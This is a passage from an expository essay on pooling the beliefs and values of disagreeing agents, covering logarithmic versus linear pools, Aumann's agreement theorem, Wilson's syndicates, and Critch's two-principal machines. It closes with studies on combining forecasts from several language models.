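| Pooling of beliefs | Value before learning | Planned value if there is no better weapon | Value after pooling the new beliefs |
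|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | −0.75 | 0.08 | −0.19 |
| Logarithmic | −0.74 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The group that pools linearly plans to fight if there is no better weapon but refuses to once it learns there is none, while the group that pools logarithmically carries out its plan. Dietrich adds that linear pooling would still break Bayes' rule if the weights varied with the members' current preferences, unless all the weight went to one member's beliefs.

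His Pareto requirement is much weaker than the weak Pareto condition, since it applies only when the members agree about the probability of everything. He argues that agreement on a single probability can also be spurious. For example, everyone may believe that Brexit will harm the British economy, some because they think government advisers said so and were right, and others because they think the advisers denied it and were wrong. This gives the group some justification for departing from an agreed probability of 0.3, but the justification seems weak when, as with Ames and Bell, nothing suggests that the members have conflicting grounds for it.

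If every member's beliefs have positive weight, the logarithmic pool also reflects what only one member has learned. Suppose only Ames discovers that the third state is false. Ames then gives it zero probability, so the pool does too, and the group's other probabilities become exactly what they would have been if Bell had also learned it. A linear pool would still give the third state 0.25. But the logarithmic pool also lets any member rule out a state for the whole group by mistake. If Ames is wrong, the third state's probability stays at zero however confident Bell is in it.

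A group that wants to preserve its members' shared preferences at the moment of choice should therefore pool linearly, and one that has to make plans and carry them out has good reason to pool logarithmically. Neither method is needed if the members can resolve their disagreement.

### Whether talking removes the disagreement

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Aumann proved that two people with the same prior probabilities must have the same probability for an event if their current probabilities for it are common knowledge. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. The result holds even if the two people have entirely different evidence.

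To see why, suppose it is common knowledge that Dick's probability for E is d and Jane's is j. Let S be the smallest set of possibilities that is commonly known to contain the truth. Dick's possible observations divide S into parts, and his probability for E must be d in every part, because otherwise it would not be common knowledge that his probability is d. The prior probability of E given S is an average of his probabilities in the parts, so it is also d. The same reasoning about Jane's observations shows that it is j. Since they started with the same prior, d = j.

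Dick and Jane can each know the other's probability and still disagree. In an example of Aumann's, there are four equally likely states, and E occurs in states 1 and 4. Dick can tell only whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}. Jane can tell only whether it is 4. If the true state is 1, Dick's probability for E is 1/2 and Jane's is 1/3, and each can work out the other's number. But Jane thinks the state might be 3, in which case Dick would not know her number. If she announces 1/3, she publicly rules out state 4. If Dick then repeats 1/2, Jane can rule out state 3, because his probability in that state would now be 0. Her own probability rises to 1/2, and they agree.

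Aumann also describes two people who start with the same uniform opinion about a coin's bias. One tosses it and gets heads, so their probability of heads on the next toss is 2/3. The other gets tails and has 1/3. If they know that each made one toss, each can infer the other's result when they exchange these probabilities, and both move to 1/2. If they don't know how many tosses the other made, they may need several rounds of exchange, because three heads in four tosses also gives 2/3.

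Dick and Jane still report probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3 after talking. If each believes what the other reports, they probably had different priors. Harsanyi held that rational people's probabilities can differ only because their information does, which would rule this out. Aumann thought his theorem might count as evidence against that view, since people who respect each other's opinions often continue to disagree. He did not consider the evidence conclusive, because each person may suspect the other of systematic errors, such as ignoring unwelcome facts. He also thought that reconciling probabilities makes sense as an indirect exchange of information, but not when the priors differ. The group therefore still has to choose a compromise when talking doesn't produce one.

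### Whether evidence removes the disagreement

People with different priors may still come to agree if they see enough of the same evidence. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the classic result of this kind in 1962. As Stewart and Nielsen explain in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*, it concerns two people who update by Bayes' rule on the same growing stream of evidence, which eventually bears on every question at issue. If every event that has zero probability for Dick also has zero probability for Jane, then Jane gives probability one to the largest difference between their probabilities for any event shrinking towards zero. If they agree about which events have zero probability, Dick does too.

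The condition about zero probabilities is essential. Suppose E is one of a long series of similar, independent events, and Dick is certain that each has a 0.1 chance while Jane is certain that each has a 0.3 chance. Dick then gives zero probability to a long-run frequency of 0.3, and Jane gives it probability one. Neither learns anything about the next event from the earlier ones, so they will never agree.

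Now suppose each is only 99% sure of their own figure and gives the other's figure a 1% chance of being right. They then satisfy the condition. If 30% of the events occur, their probabilities for the next event change as follows.

| Events observed | Dick | Jane | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.102 | 0.298 | 0.196 |
| 20 | 0.136 | 0.300 | 0.164 |
| 50 | 0.291 | 0.300 | 0.009 |

After 20 events they disagree almost as much as at the start, and after 50 they nearly agree.

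Schervish and Seidenfeld extended the result to larger communities in 1990. They required every member's probabilities to be a weighted average of the same finitely many opinions, and all these opinions and averages to give zero probability to the same events. The whole community then merges uniformly, which means that for any margin, after some time no two members differ by more than that margin. This works because two averages can't be further apart than the two most distant opinions being averaged. In some other infinite communities, each pair of members may merge without the whole community merging uniformly. *Two perspectives on consensus for (Bayesian) inference and decisions* presents these results alongside the theorem on shared preferences.

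Both results describe what happens eventually, but not how soon. Before then, shared evidence can increase disagreement. For example, two doctors who each give an allergy a probability of 0.5 will disagree after a positive test if one trusts the test and the other thinks the laboratory swapped the labels. The patient may need treatment long before further tests show which doctor is right. Some decisions also concern a one-time event, with no earlier cases to learn from.

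Merging doesn't remove the original impossibility at any finite stage either. If Dick and Jane keep their different utilities for r while they observe the series, they still differ in both belief and value after 50 events, so they still have no Bayesian compromise. But the violation at the midpoint is much smaller, because the constant k that limits its size falls from about 0.0147 to about 0.0007. Evidence about E gives them no reason to change how much they like r, so any further reduction has to come from their beliefs.

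## Dividing the payoff and betting on the disagreement

So far, every act has given Dick and Jane the same outcome. If the outcome is money, they can also choose how to divide it, and the division can depend on whether E occurs. Jane thinks E is more likely than Dick does, so both may welcome a bet that gives her more if E occurs and him more if it does not. Such bets allow some groups to act as one Bayesian agent even though their members disagree.

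### Wilson's syndicates

The economist Robert Wilson studied what he called syndicates, groups that choose a risky project together and share the money it brings in. In *A Pareto-Optimal Dividend Policy* (1967), he found a special case in which a syndicate acts like one person whose probabilities and attitude to risk combine those of its members. In *The Theory of Syndicates* (1968), he asked when this happens in general.

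Each member of a syndicate cares only about their own share of the payoff, dislikes risk and calculates expected utility using their own probabilities. A sharing rule specifies how to divide each possible total payoff in each state. The rule is efficient if no other rule would raise one member's expected utility without lowering another's.

An efficient rule maximises a weighted sum of Dick's and Jane's expected utilities. In each state, the group should therefore shift money between them until one more dollar would add the same amount to the sum whoever received it:

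w₁ × P₁(s) × u₁′(x₁) = w₂ × P₂(s) × u₂′(x₂) = μ(x, s).

Here x₁ and x₂ are Dick's and Jane's shares of the total x, and u′ is marginal utility, the extra utility from one more dollar. The common value μ(x, s) is what one more dollar in state s is worth to the group. A single Bayesian agent would value that dollar at P(s) × u′(x). So the group acts like a single Bayesian agent if μ is the product of a factor that depends only on the state and a factor that depends only on the total. The first factor gives the group's probabilities, and the second gives its marginal utility.

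### Members with constant risk tolerance

In the simplest groups that pass this test, each member has an exponential utility, u(x) = −exp(−x/t), where t is that person's risk tolerance in dollars. This tolerance does not change with wealth. Someone with a tolerance of $100 would risk losing at most about $49 for an even chance of winning $100.

Let Dick's tolerance be t₁ and Jane's t₂. Dick's marginal utility is exp(−x₁/t₁)/t₁, so taking logarithms of the condition for efficient sharing gives

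x₁ = t₁ × [ln P₁(s) − ln μ] + a constant.

Jane's share has the same form. Adding the two shares gives the total:

x = t₁ × ln P₁(s) + t₂ × ln P₂(s) − (t₁ + t₂) × ln μ + a constant.

Solving for μ gives

μ(x, s) = C × P₁(s)^(t₁/(t₁ + t₂)) × P₂(s)^(t₂/(t₁ + t₂)) × exp(−x/(t₁ + t₂)).

Apart from a constant, the last factor is the marginal utility of a person with risk tolerance t₁ + t₂. The two factors before it form a logarithmic pool in which each member's weight is their share of the group's total tolerance. The group therefore acts like one Bayesian who tolerates as much risk as Dick and Jane combined.

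If Dick and Jane have equal tolerances, the geometric means are √(0.1 × 0.3) = 0.173 for E and √(0.9 × 0.7) = 0.794 for "not E". Rescaling them to add up to one gives the group a P(E) of about 0.179. If Jane's tolerance were three times Dick's, the group's P(E) would be about 0.234.

*Representing Aggregate Belief through the Competitive Equilibrium of a Securities Market* (Pennock and Wellman, 2013) derives the same pool from a market. Suppose Dick and Jane can trade tickets that pay $1 if E occurs, and each has a tolerance of $100. At 17.9 cents a ticket, Jane wants to buy about 67.5 tickets and Dick wants to sell the same number. If they also split the group's income equally, this trade makes their shares efficient.

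| Person | Result of the bet if E occurs | Result if E does not occur | Gain the person expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dick | −$55.41 | +$12.09 | $5.34 |
| Jane | +$55.41 | −$12.09 | $8.16 |

Different weights in the sum would add a fixed payment from one of them to the other but would not change the number of tickets.

Formulas for pooling opinions usually don't specify where the members' weights come from. In the market they come from risk tolerance, because people who mind risk less place larger bets. One advantage is that people back their opinions with money, but a bold trader counts for more than a cautious one even if she knows less. Pennock and Wellman also assume that traders don't revise their beliefs when they see the price. This assumption fits Dick and Jane, who have finished learning from each other.

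The result requires everyone to be at least somewhat risk-averse. A risk-neutral trader would keep buying or selling until the price matched their own belief. *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets* (2022) describes a market in which such traders deal with a market maker one after another. The price in that market moves to each trader's belief in turn and may never settle.

### How the bet produces agreement

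After betting, Dick and Jane agree about which projects to accept, although they still disagree about E. Suppose someone offers the group a ticket that pays $10 if E occurs, and Dick and Jane would split its cost and payoff equally. The highest price each would want the group to pay is as follows.

| Person | Without the bet | With the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Dick | $0.98 | $1.75 |
| Jane | $2.95 | $1.75 |

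Dick still thinks the ticket has only a 10% chance of paying. But he has bet against E and will be $55 poorer if it occurs, so he now values money in that case more. Jane will be $55 richer if E occurs, so she now values money in that case less. With this bet in place, both would exchange money between the case where E occurs and the case where it doesn't at the same rate.

The group's 0.179 is therefore best understood as a price. Both members will buy small tickets on E below 17.9 cents and sell them above that, but neither thinks the chance of E is 17.9%, so a newspaper could not report the number as their opinion of how likely E is.

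With constant tolerances, this agreement extends to every project. The size of Dick's utility is his marginal utility times his tolerance, so his expected utility from any project is a fixed multiple of the group's. The same is true of Jane, so either of them could choose projects for both. Aase (2022) reports in *Optimal Risk Sharing in Society* that members with different beliefs all agree in this way only when their risk tolerances are constant.

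### Which other groups pass the test

Groups whose members all have logarithmic utility, u(x) = ln(x), can also act as one Bayesian. Marginal utility is then 1/x, so Dick's share in state s is w₁ × P₁(s)/μ and Jane's is w₂ × P₂(s)/μ. Adding them up gives

μ(x, s) = [w₁ × P₁(s) + w₂ × P₂(s)] / x.

The group's belief is now a linear pool. With equal weights, its P(E) is 0.2. Jane receives three quarters of the money if E occurs, and Dick receives 9/16 of it if E does not occur.

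So the right way to average beliefs depends on how people feel about risk. Gollier's *Who should we believe?* (2003) shows that efficient sharing leads to geometric averaging only when risk tolerance is constant and arithmetic averaging only when utility is logarithmic. More generally, if one member of any efficient group thinks one state 1% more likely than another and everyone else thinks the two equally likely, the group should raise the first state's relative probability by 1% times that member's share of the group's risk tolerance. A member whom the others fully insure bears no risk and has no influence on the group's belief.

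These shares can change as the group becomes richer. Suppose Dick's utility is ln(x) and Jane's is 2√x, with x in thousands of dollars, and the group weights them equally. The relative value of one more dollar in each state then implies a probability for E that changes with the group's wealth.

| Total in both states | Implied P(E) |
|---|---|
| $10 | 0.107 |
| $1,000 | 0.216 |
| $100,000 | 0.290 |

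When the total is small, Dick receives most of it and the group behaves almost as if it had his belief. When the total is large, Jane receives most of it and the implied probability approaches hers, so no single probability describes the group across all totals. In Gollier's terms, the group's utility depends on the state even though neither member's does.

Gollier credits Wilson with the condition that prevents this. Every member's risk tolerance must change linearly with wealth, and at the same rate. That rate is zero for exponential utility and one for logarithmic utility, where risk tolerance equals wealth. The last example fails the condition because Jane's tolerance rises by two dollars for each dollar she receives, while Dick's rises by only one.

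Wilson held that a group whose members have different beliefs acts as one Bayesian exactly when, in each state, every member's share is a linear function of the total payoff. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983), in *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules*, corrected this by showing that linear shares are sufficient but not necessary.

Amershi and Stoeckenius's counterexample has three people. The first two have logarithmic utilities and different beliefs. The third has a square-root utility, and her belief is the average of theirs. The first two act together as one Bayesian with that average belief. Because the third person shares this belief, all three can also act as one Bayesian, although the resulting shares are not linear.

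The order in which such a group forms can matter. If the person with square-root utility first teamed up with only one of the people with logarithmic utility, the two could not act as one Bayesian, so they could not describe their partnership by a single belief and a single utility when recruiting the other person with logarithmic utility. Wilson's original condition is correct for a group of only two people who disagree.

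### Why the 1989 theorem still holds

Dick and Jane have different beliefs, and each wants money for himself or herself. The theorem of Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish still does not rule out their acting as one Bayesian, because it concerns acts that fix what each member gets in each state. A syndicate ranks only totals, on the understanding that its members will divide each total efficiently.

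If we describe outcomes in full, as pairs such as "$60 for Dick and $40 for Jane", the theorem applies. Dick and Jane then have different utilities for the outcomes, like Hammond's self-interested agents, and the group's weighted sum of expected utilities does not come from one belief and one state-independent utility. Even with equal weights in that sum, Jane's utility counts three times as much as Dick's if E occurs and seven ninths as much if it does not.

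Because of this change in weights, the sharing rule gives Jane more money if E occurs, until an extra dollar is worth the same to the group whoever receives it. With logarithmic utilities, Jane's share of the money if E occurs equals her share of the weight, three quarters. The weights now affect only how much money each person receives, whereas they made the group's value for a prize r vary with the state when both people had to receive the same prize.

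Without side bets, the syndicate's ranking can violate a preference that Dick and Jane share. In the earlier example, Dick gives the three states probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and Jane gives them 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. With equal constant tolerances, their syndicate gives the third state a probability of 0.224, so it would pay 22 cents for a small ticket that pays $1 in that state. If Dick and Jane had to split all income equally and could not bet, both would object, since each thinks the ticket is worth 20 cents.

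If they can bet, Dick bets on the first state and Jane on the second, so each expects to be richer in the state they consider most likely. Neither bet pays off in the third state, so money there becomes more valuable, and both would now pay 22 cents. The logarithmic pool's odd treatment of an agreed probability is correct for this group because it reflects the side bets.

This solution depends on having something to divide. Dick and Jane can't each have a different version of a bridge or a law. They could still bet money on E, but the bet would not give them a common belief and a common utility for the bridge itself.

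### A machine that serves two principals

A group can also settle bets through how it makes later decisions. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers two principals (people, companies or states) with different beliefs and utilities who build a machine to act for both of them. Before the machine starts, they agree on its policy, which specifies what it will do after every possible series of observations and actions.

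A policy is efficient in this setting if no other policy would give both principals a higher expected utility, where each uses their own beliefs. Critch allows the machine to choose at random between policies at the start. The achievable pairs of expected utilities then form a convex set, and every efficient policy maximises a weighted sum

w₁ × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × E₂[U₂],

where E₁ is an expectation that uses the first principal's beliefs and E₂ is one that uses the second's.

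To see what this implies, suppose the machine makes one observation, o, and then takes one action, a. The expected utility of a policy is an average over the possible observations, so we can choose the best action for each observation separately. After seeing o, the machine should choose the action that maximises

w₁ × P₁(o) × E₁[U₁ given o and a] + w₂ × P₂(o) × E₂[U₂ given o and a].

The machine must therefore use each principal's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that principal. It must also multiply each principal's initial weight by the probability that principal gave to the whole series of observations so far, given the actions the machine took. The principal who predicted better gains influence over the machine's goals as well as its forecasts.

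If the principals have the same beliefs, both weights change by the same factor, so their ratio stays fixed. This is Harsanyi's case, in which the machine can maximise a fixed weighted sum of utilities.

### Betting on the colour of a cake

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates the result with a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

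An even split gives each of them 20. The robot could instead give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy. The policy makes the colour matter to the robot even though it didn't matter to Alice and Bob, much as a bet on a celebrity's year of birth makes that year matter to whoever holds the stakes.

A robot with fixed weights could not carry out this policy. If Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r, the robot's weighted sum is 30r if Alice gets the whole cake, 20 if they split it and 30(1 − r) if Bob gets it all. So whatever the colour, the robot gives Alice everything if r is above 2/3, gives Bob everything if r is below 1/3, and splits the cake if r is between 1/3 and 2/3.

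With shifting weights, the robot can start by giving Alice and Bob a weight of 1/2 each. If the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9, which is above 2/3, so she gets the whole cake. If it is green, Bob's weight becomes 0.9 and he gets the whole cake.

Now suppose Alice is only 60% sure of red and Bob only 60% sure of green. A red cake raises Alice's weight to 0.6, which is not enough for the robot to give her the whole cake, so it splits the cake whatever its colour. Alice and Bob both prefer this because their disagreement is too small to make a bet worthwhile. A bet would give each an expected utility of only 0.6 × 30 = 18.

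Small disagreements can still add up. Suppose the robot sees two test cakes before it divides a third, and that for each test cake independently, Alice still gives red a 60% chance and Bob gives it 40%. If both are red, Alice's and Bob's weights are in the ratio 0.36 to 0.16, so her weight is about 0.69 and she gets the third cake. If both are green, Bob gets it, and otherwise they share it. Each expects 0.36 × 30 + 0.48 × 20 = 20.4, slightly more than the 20 from an even split.

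### The imagined coin

We can also describe the machine as an ordinary Bayesian agent that doesn't know how a coin landed. Someone tosses the coin before the machine starts and hides the result. If it lands heads, the world works as Alice believes and only her utility counts. If it lands tails, the world works as Bob believes and only his utility counts. The chance of heads is Alice's starting weight.

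The expected utility of any policy in this imagined world equals the weighted sum, so a policy is efficient for Alice and Bob if and only if it is optimal there for some bias of the coin. The weights shift because the machine learns how the coin landed. A red cake is nine times as likely after heads as after tails, so by Bayes' rule a machine that began with even odds becomes 90% confident of heads when it sees one.

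The coin also explains the strange values of the group that gave Dick and Jane equal weight. Suppose heads means Dick's belief and utility, and tails means Jane's. If E occurs, the machine's probability for tails rises to 3/4, so it values r at 0.325, as that group did. If E does not occur, it values r at 0.231. On this description, E affects the value of r only as evidence about the coin, on which that value depends.

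This machine satisfies every Bayesian axiom except state-independence, and its utility varies only with the coin. But neither Dick nor Jane believes in the coin. Dick doesn't think there is an even chance that Jane's tastes are correct, and learning that E occurred would not change his own. Critch calls the coin a fiction that connects how the world is with what one ought to pursue, and notes that many people consider mixing the two a mistake.

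He also suggests that some people may reason in roughly this way. Someone who acted on a mixture of several outlooks, each with its own beliefs and values, would come to favour some values as evidence arrived, and this might feel like discovering the answer to a moral question. The conjecture is interesting as moral psychology, but the theorem doesn't support it, since it shows only that the calculations are the same.

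*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) uses the coin in a method for building such a machine. An existing method for planning under uncertainty can treat the coin as one more hidden fact about the environment. Desai and colleagues built a simple agent this way and observed it settling bets between its principals in a simple environment.

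### Honest reports and outside options

The theorem assumes that the principals' beliefs are common knowledge and that neither wants to revise them after learning the other's. This is a demanding assumption for a bet, because if Alice knows that Bob has seen something she has not, his eagerness to bet on green gives her a reason to doubt that the cake will be red. Critch suggests that she might then give up some weight in exchange for his information, but he leaves open how to arrange such a trade.

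The principals may also gain by lying about their beliefs. Suppose Bob is 90% sure of green, Alice is 60% sure of red, and the robot starts from equal weights. If both tell the truth, Alice's weight is 0.86 after a red cake and 0.31 after a green one, so she gets the whole cake if it is red and none if it is green. She then expects 0.6 × 30 = 18. But if she says she is 50% sure of red, her weight after a green cake is 0.36, just enough for an even split, and she still gets the whole cake if it is red. By her real belief, she now expects 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 20 = 26.

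An efficient policy can be worse for one principal than having no agreement. In the example, if Alice could insist on an even split, she would reject the truthful policy, because it is worth 18 to her and the even split is worth 20. A policy that serves only Bob is also efficient. The principals therefore still have to bargain over the starting weights, since the theorem specifies only how those weights should change afterwards.

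### The loser's reason to back out

After the robot sees a red cake, Bob has lost the bet and would rather have an even split. If either principal could cancel the agreement at that point and insist on half the cake, the bet would not hold, and both would expect 20 instead of 27. Critch and Russell acknowledge that such contracts work only if the principals remain willing to honour them once the bets are settled.

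The temptation grows if the machine runs for a long time. In the earlier series of events like E, Dick and Jane were each 99% sure of their own figure for the frequency, and Jane's figure proved right. After 50 events, they almost agree about the next one, but a machine that started with equal weights would give Dick's utility a weight of only about 1%, because Jane predicted the series much better.

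Dick won't regain that weight through later observations, since the two now make nearly the same predictions. He might reasonably feel that a poor forecast about E shouldn't make the machine neglect what he cares about for the rest of its existence. One reply is that he accepted this risk in return for a large share of control if he turned out to be right, but that would be more convincing if he had understood how quickly the weights could move. The principals could set a minimum weight for each side, but both would be giving something up, judged by their original beliefs.

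### Whether the bets deserve respect

The cake bet resembles the duel between two gentlemen who are each sure of winning. Alice prefers the bet to an even split only if the chance of red is above 2/3, and Bob prefers it only if that chance is below 1/3. No single probability would make both of them prefer the bet, so their agreement fails the no-betting condition. Their utilities add up to 30 under the bet, whatever the colour of the cake, and 40 under the even split.

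More observations make the conflict worse. The next table returns to the test cakes, with 60% and 40% beliefs, and compares Alice's and Bob's expectations with those of an observer who thinks red and green are equally likely.

| Test cakes the robot sees | Utility that Alice and Bob each expect | Utility the observer expects for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 20.4 | 17.5 |
| 25 | 25.8 | 16.5 |

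Alice and Bob still have only one cake to divide. Each becomes more optimistic because each expects a long series of test cakes to prove their own view right. To the observer, the series mostly makes it more likely that either Alice or Bob will get nothing.

Critch defends the policy on practical grounds: if a shared machine did not settle bets that both principals want, they would find it less attractive and might build separate machines instead. He and Russell fear that, for two countries with powerful AI systems, this could lead to an arms race in which each side has less time to make its own system safe. On this view, the purpose of the policy is to secure an agreement, and it need not express beliefs and values that the principals share.

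This seems a good defence if the principals own what they stake and understand the terms. Dick and Jane could bet their own money privately whatever the group thought. Gollier notes that his theory differs from Mongin's work and that of Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler because it allows people to trade. The defence is weaker if other people bear the losses. Two governments might each be confident enough to stake their citizens' interests on a forecast, but about half of those citizens would lose, and they may never have shared their government's confidence.

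## Combining the judgements of several AI systems

Many firms now consult several AI systems and have to turn the answers into one decision. If the systems share an objective, such as the firm's profit, and differ only in their forecasts, the firm can average the forecasts and respect every preference the systems share. If they share forecasts but differ in their objectives, it can average the objectives. If they differ in both, the decision can depend on what the firm asks the systems for.

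### Two advisers with Dick's and Jane's numbers

Suppose a firm has two AI advisers, one with Dick's probability and utility and the other with Jane's. Let E be the event that a regulator approves a product, r* a large contract, r a small contract and r_* no contract. The firm must choose between F and G, the acts used earlier to rule out the midpoint, with e = 0.01.

| What each adviser reports | Combined value of F | Combined value of G | Firm's choice |
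|---|---|---|---|
| A recommendation | – | – | F, unanimously |
| The expected utility of each act | 0.088 | 0.078 | F |
| P(E) and U(r), which the firm averages | 0.076 | 0.081 | G |

All three methods seem reasonable, but the last leads to an act that neither adviser would recommend. If the firm has delegated the decision to its advisers, it should probably choose F. If it treats their numbers only as evidence about the product and its own interests, it has some reason to choose G.

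A firm that knows its own objective can avoid the conflict by giving that objective to both advisers. If it tells them to use U(r) = 0.25, each prefers G by 0.005, and so does a group that averages their forecasts. Dick and Jane could not adopt an assigned objective without giving up their own tastes, but AI systems may be able to, provided that they act on the objective in the instructions and on the probabilities they report.

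### Whether a language model has one probability and one utility

Most of the evidence concerns large language models, which are trained to predict text and then to give useful answers. Their choices between outcomes can be quite consistent. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes an experiment in which seven models chose between pairs of outcomes in four areas, including countries and policies. A single utility scale for each model and area predicted 94.4% of the choices not used to fit it. But choices between stated outcomes don't test beliefs, and such preferences can fail to work as incentives, as the paper's title indicates.

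In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) put 16 questions to nine models about each of 500 cases in three areas. In one area, the cases were patients who might have chronic kidney disease. Some questions were about how likely the disease was, and others were about whether to test the patient, given how bad each kind of error would be or the odds of a bet. Smolin and Wilder inferred a single degree of belief for each case from a model's answers to some questions and used it to predict the other answers. For the strongest models, these predictions put roughly 80% to 95% of comparisons in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were less predictable, and they often needed a higher probability to act when the question was framed as a bet with equivalent stakes.

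Even so, a model's belief can change from one run to the next. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times and sampled several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in a model's answers to the same case came from differences in the reasoning. Two copies of one model can therefore disagree about E, as Dick and Jane do.

A reported probability may also leave out information that a model uses. If it included all the information the model used in a diagnosis, an observer who knew the probability would learn nothing more from the model's decision about whether the patient was ill. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* with four models on four medical tasks, and found that the decisions added information in all 16 combinations. Adding the decision to the reported probability usually reduced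 the error in predicting the illness only modestly, by about 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout and by 5% or 6% for the other three models.

The evidence on values is weaker. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) used the same four models and estimated how much weight each model's decisions gave to avoiding a missed illness, a false alarm and a refusal to diagnose. The estimated weights, together with the model's reported probabilities, matched between 61% and 82% of its decisions. The weights the models reported matched only 24% to 60%. A firm that averaged self-reported values would therefore often be averaging values that don't fit the models' decisions.

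Giving the models an objective worked only partly. When the prompt specified the costs, the costs implied by the models' decisions usually moved in the right direction, but often by too much or too little. For GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, they moved the wrong way in 12.5% of cases. When the prompt supplied a probability, the models' decisions became more consistent, but the models were also less likely to refuse to diagnose, as if refusing had become more costly. It is as though Dick changed how much he liked r when he heard a new forecast for E. A firm that gives its advisers a common forecast can't assume that their values will stay the same.

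*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) reports a similar problem in small models, which act against their stated beliefs and change those beliefs once payoffs appear. The researchers trained such models on their own earlier beliefs, paired with the action that maximises expected utility under them. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) applies a more lenient test, fitting a utility function to each model's choices of contracts using the model's own estimate of its chance of success. All the fitted functions rise with profit.

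None of these studies tests the full axioms of Anscombe and Aumann, or compares two models' beliefs and values to find choices like F and G. Treating the strongest models as roughly Bayesian seems reasonable for simple decisions with a stated objective, but much less so when a model has to supply the values itself.

### How well pooled forecasts perform

Forecasts are usually measured by the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If E does not occur, Dick scores 0.01 and Jane 0.09, an average of 0.05, while a pooled forecast of 0.2 scores 0.04. If E occurs, their average is 0.65 and the pool scores 0.64. In both cases the pool's score is better than the members' average by 0.01, which is the variance of their forecasts. The pool can still score worse than the better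 member, as it does against Dick when E does not occur.

Repeated runs of one system can provide this benefit. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that averaging more independent forecasts lowered the score sharply from one forecast to five, and modestly from five to fifteen.

In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether two weaker models can match a stronger one. They compared 70 AI forecasters in 16 groups, learned weights for each pair on half of a group's questions and scored the pair on the other half. When they combined probabilities directly, at least one weaker pair matched or beat the best model in 11 groups. When they combined log-odds, as the logarithmic pool does, this happened in eight. However, they identified the successful pairs after seeing the test scores. Of all 1,121 pairs, 28% succeeded with learned weights on the probabilities and 6%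 with a simple average. Adding a third model helped slightly, but adding more did not consistently help.

Learned weights can break the weak Pareto condition because they need not add up to one. For example, weights of 0.5 and 0.3 turn two forecasts of 0.5 into a pooled forecast of 0.4. A firm that used this pool would choose a lottery with a 0.45 chance of a prize over a bet on the event, although the bet is better according to both models' forecasts.

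In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) found an even clearer departure when he trained a logistic regression to combine forecasts he had collected from 15 models. Nine models received negative weights, so the combined forecast fell when one of them raised its probability. The size of a model's weight depended more on how independent its errors were than on its accuracy.

On 94 questions whose answers could not have been in any model's training data, the regression had a Brier score of 0.241 and the simple average 0.313. Answering 0.5 to every question would score 0.25, so neither result is impressive. The models also had to answer without searching for news. Still, the comparison shows why a firm might override a forecast that all its advisers share. If past results show that they all overestimate a certain kind of event, the firm should correct for that. The weak Pareto condition suits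 members whose preferences have authority, which a machine's forecasts may lack.

Pooling judgements does not always help. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a tournament in which models ranked new ventures by their prospects. The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the results. Adding another strong model raised this to 0.77, which was not a statistically significant improvement, and combining all 20 models did worse than the best model alone.

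### Errors that the models share

Averaging cancels errors only if the models make different ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven model families judge questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. To estimate how many independent votes a panel of k judges was worth, he used the formula

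k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ),

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. On the main dataset φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of these questions, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Some of the "errors" may be defensible, because Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagree. But he also found an effective panel size of two in a separate test where the models chose the better of two answers.

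Agreement among AI advisers can therefore mislead for two opposite reasons. Dick and Jane agree on F because their differences offset each other, which Levi's test of borrowed beliefs would reveal. Exchanging beliefs would not reveal the errors of Kohli's judges, who agree on wrong answers because they are too similar.

The obvious remedy is to choose models that make different mistakes. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) finds that, with a limit of five forecasts, the best approach was to divide them among four models. The model that was hardest to replace was only the third most accurate, but its forecasts were the least like the others'. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), deliberation improved accuracy in groups of different models but not in groups of copies of one model.

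Copies can still be useful if they do different parts of a task. In *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026) study systems that give copies of one model different prompts and combine the results. They describe an output by how much of each characteristic it contains, such as the number of references on each topic in a reading list. The designer can request only broad topics, and the model cannot produce every mixture.

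Combining outputs can give the designer something new in three ways. It can produce a mixture that no copy could produce, cover characteristics that the separate outputs lack, or avoid a limit that constrained each copy, as when two outputs at the edge of the model's abilities combine into one that is not at the edge. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan prove that if none of these happens, the designer can get nothing from combination that a single copy couldn't provide, however crude the prompts. Even if one of them does happen, combination may still add nothing.

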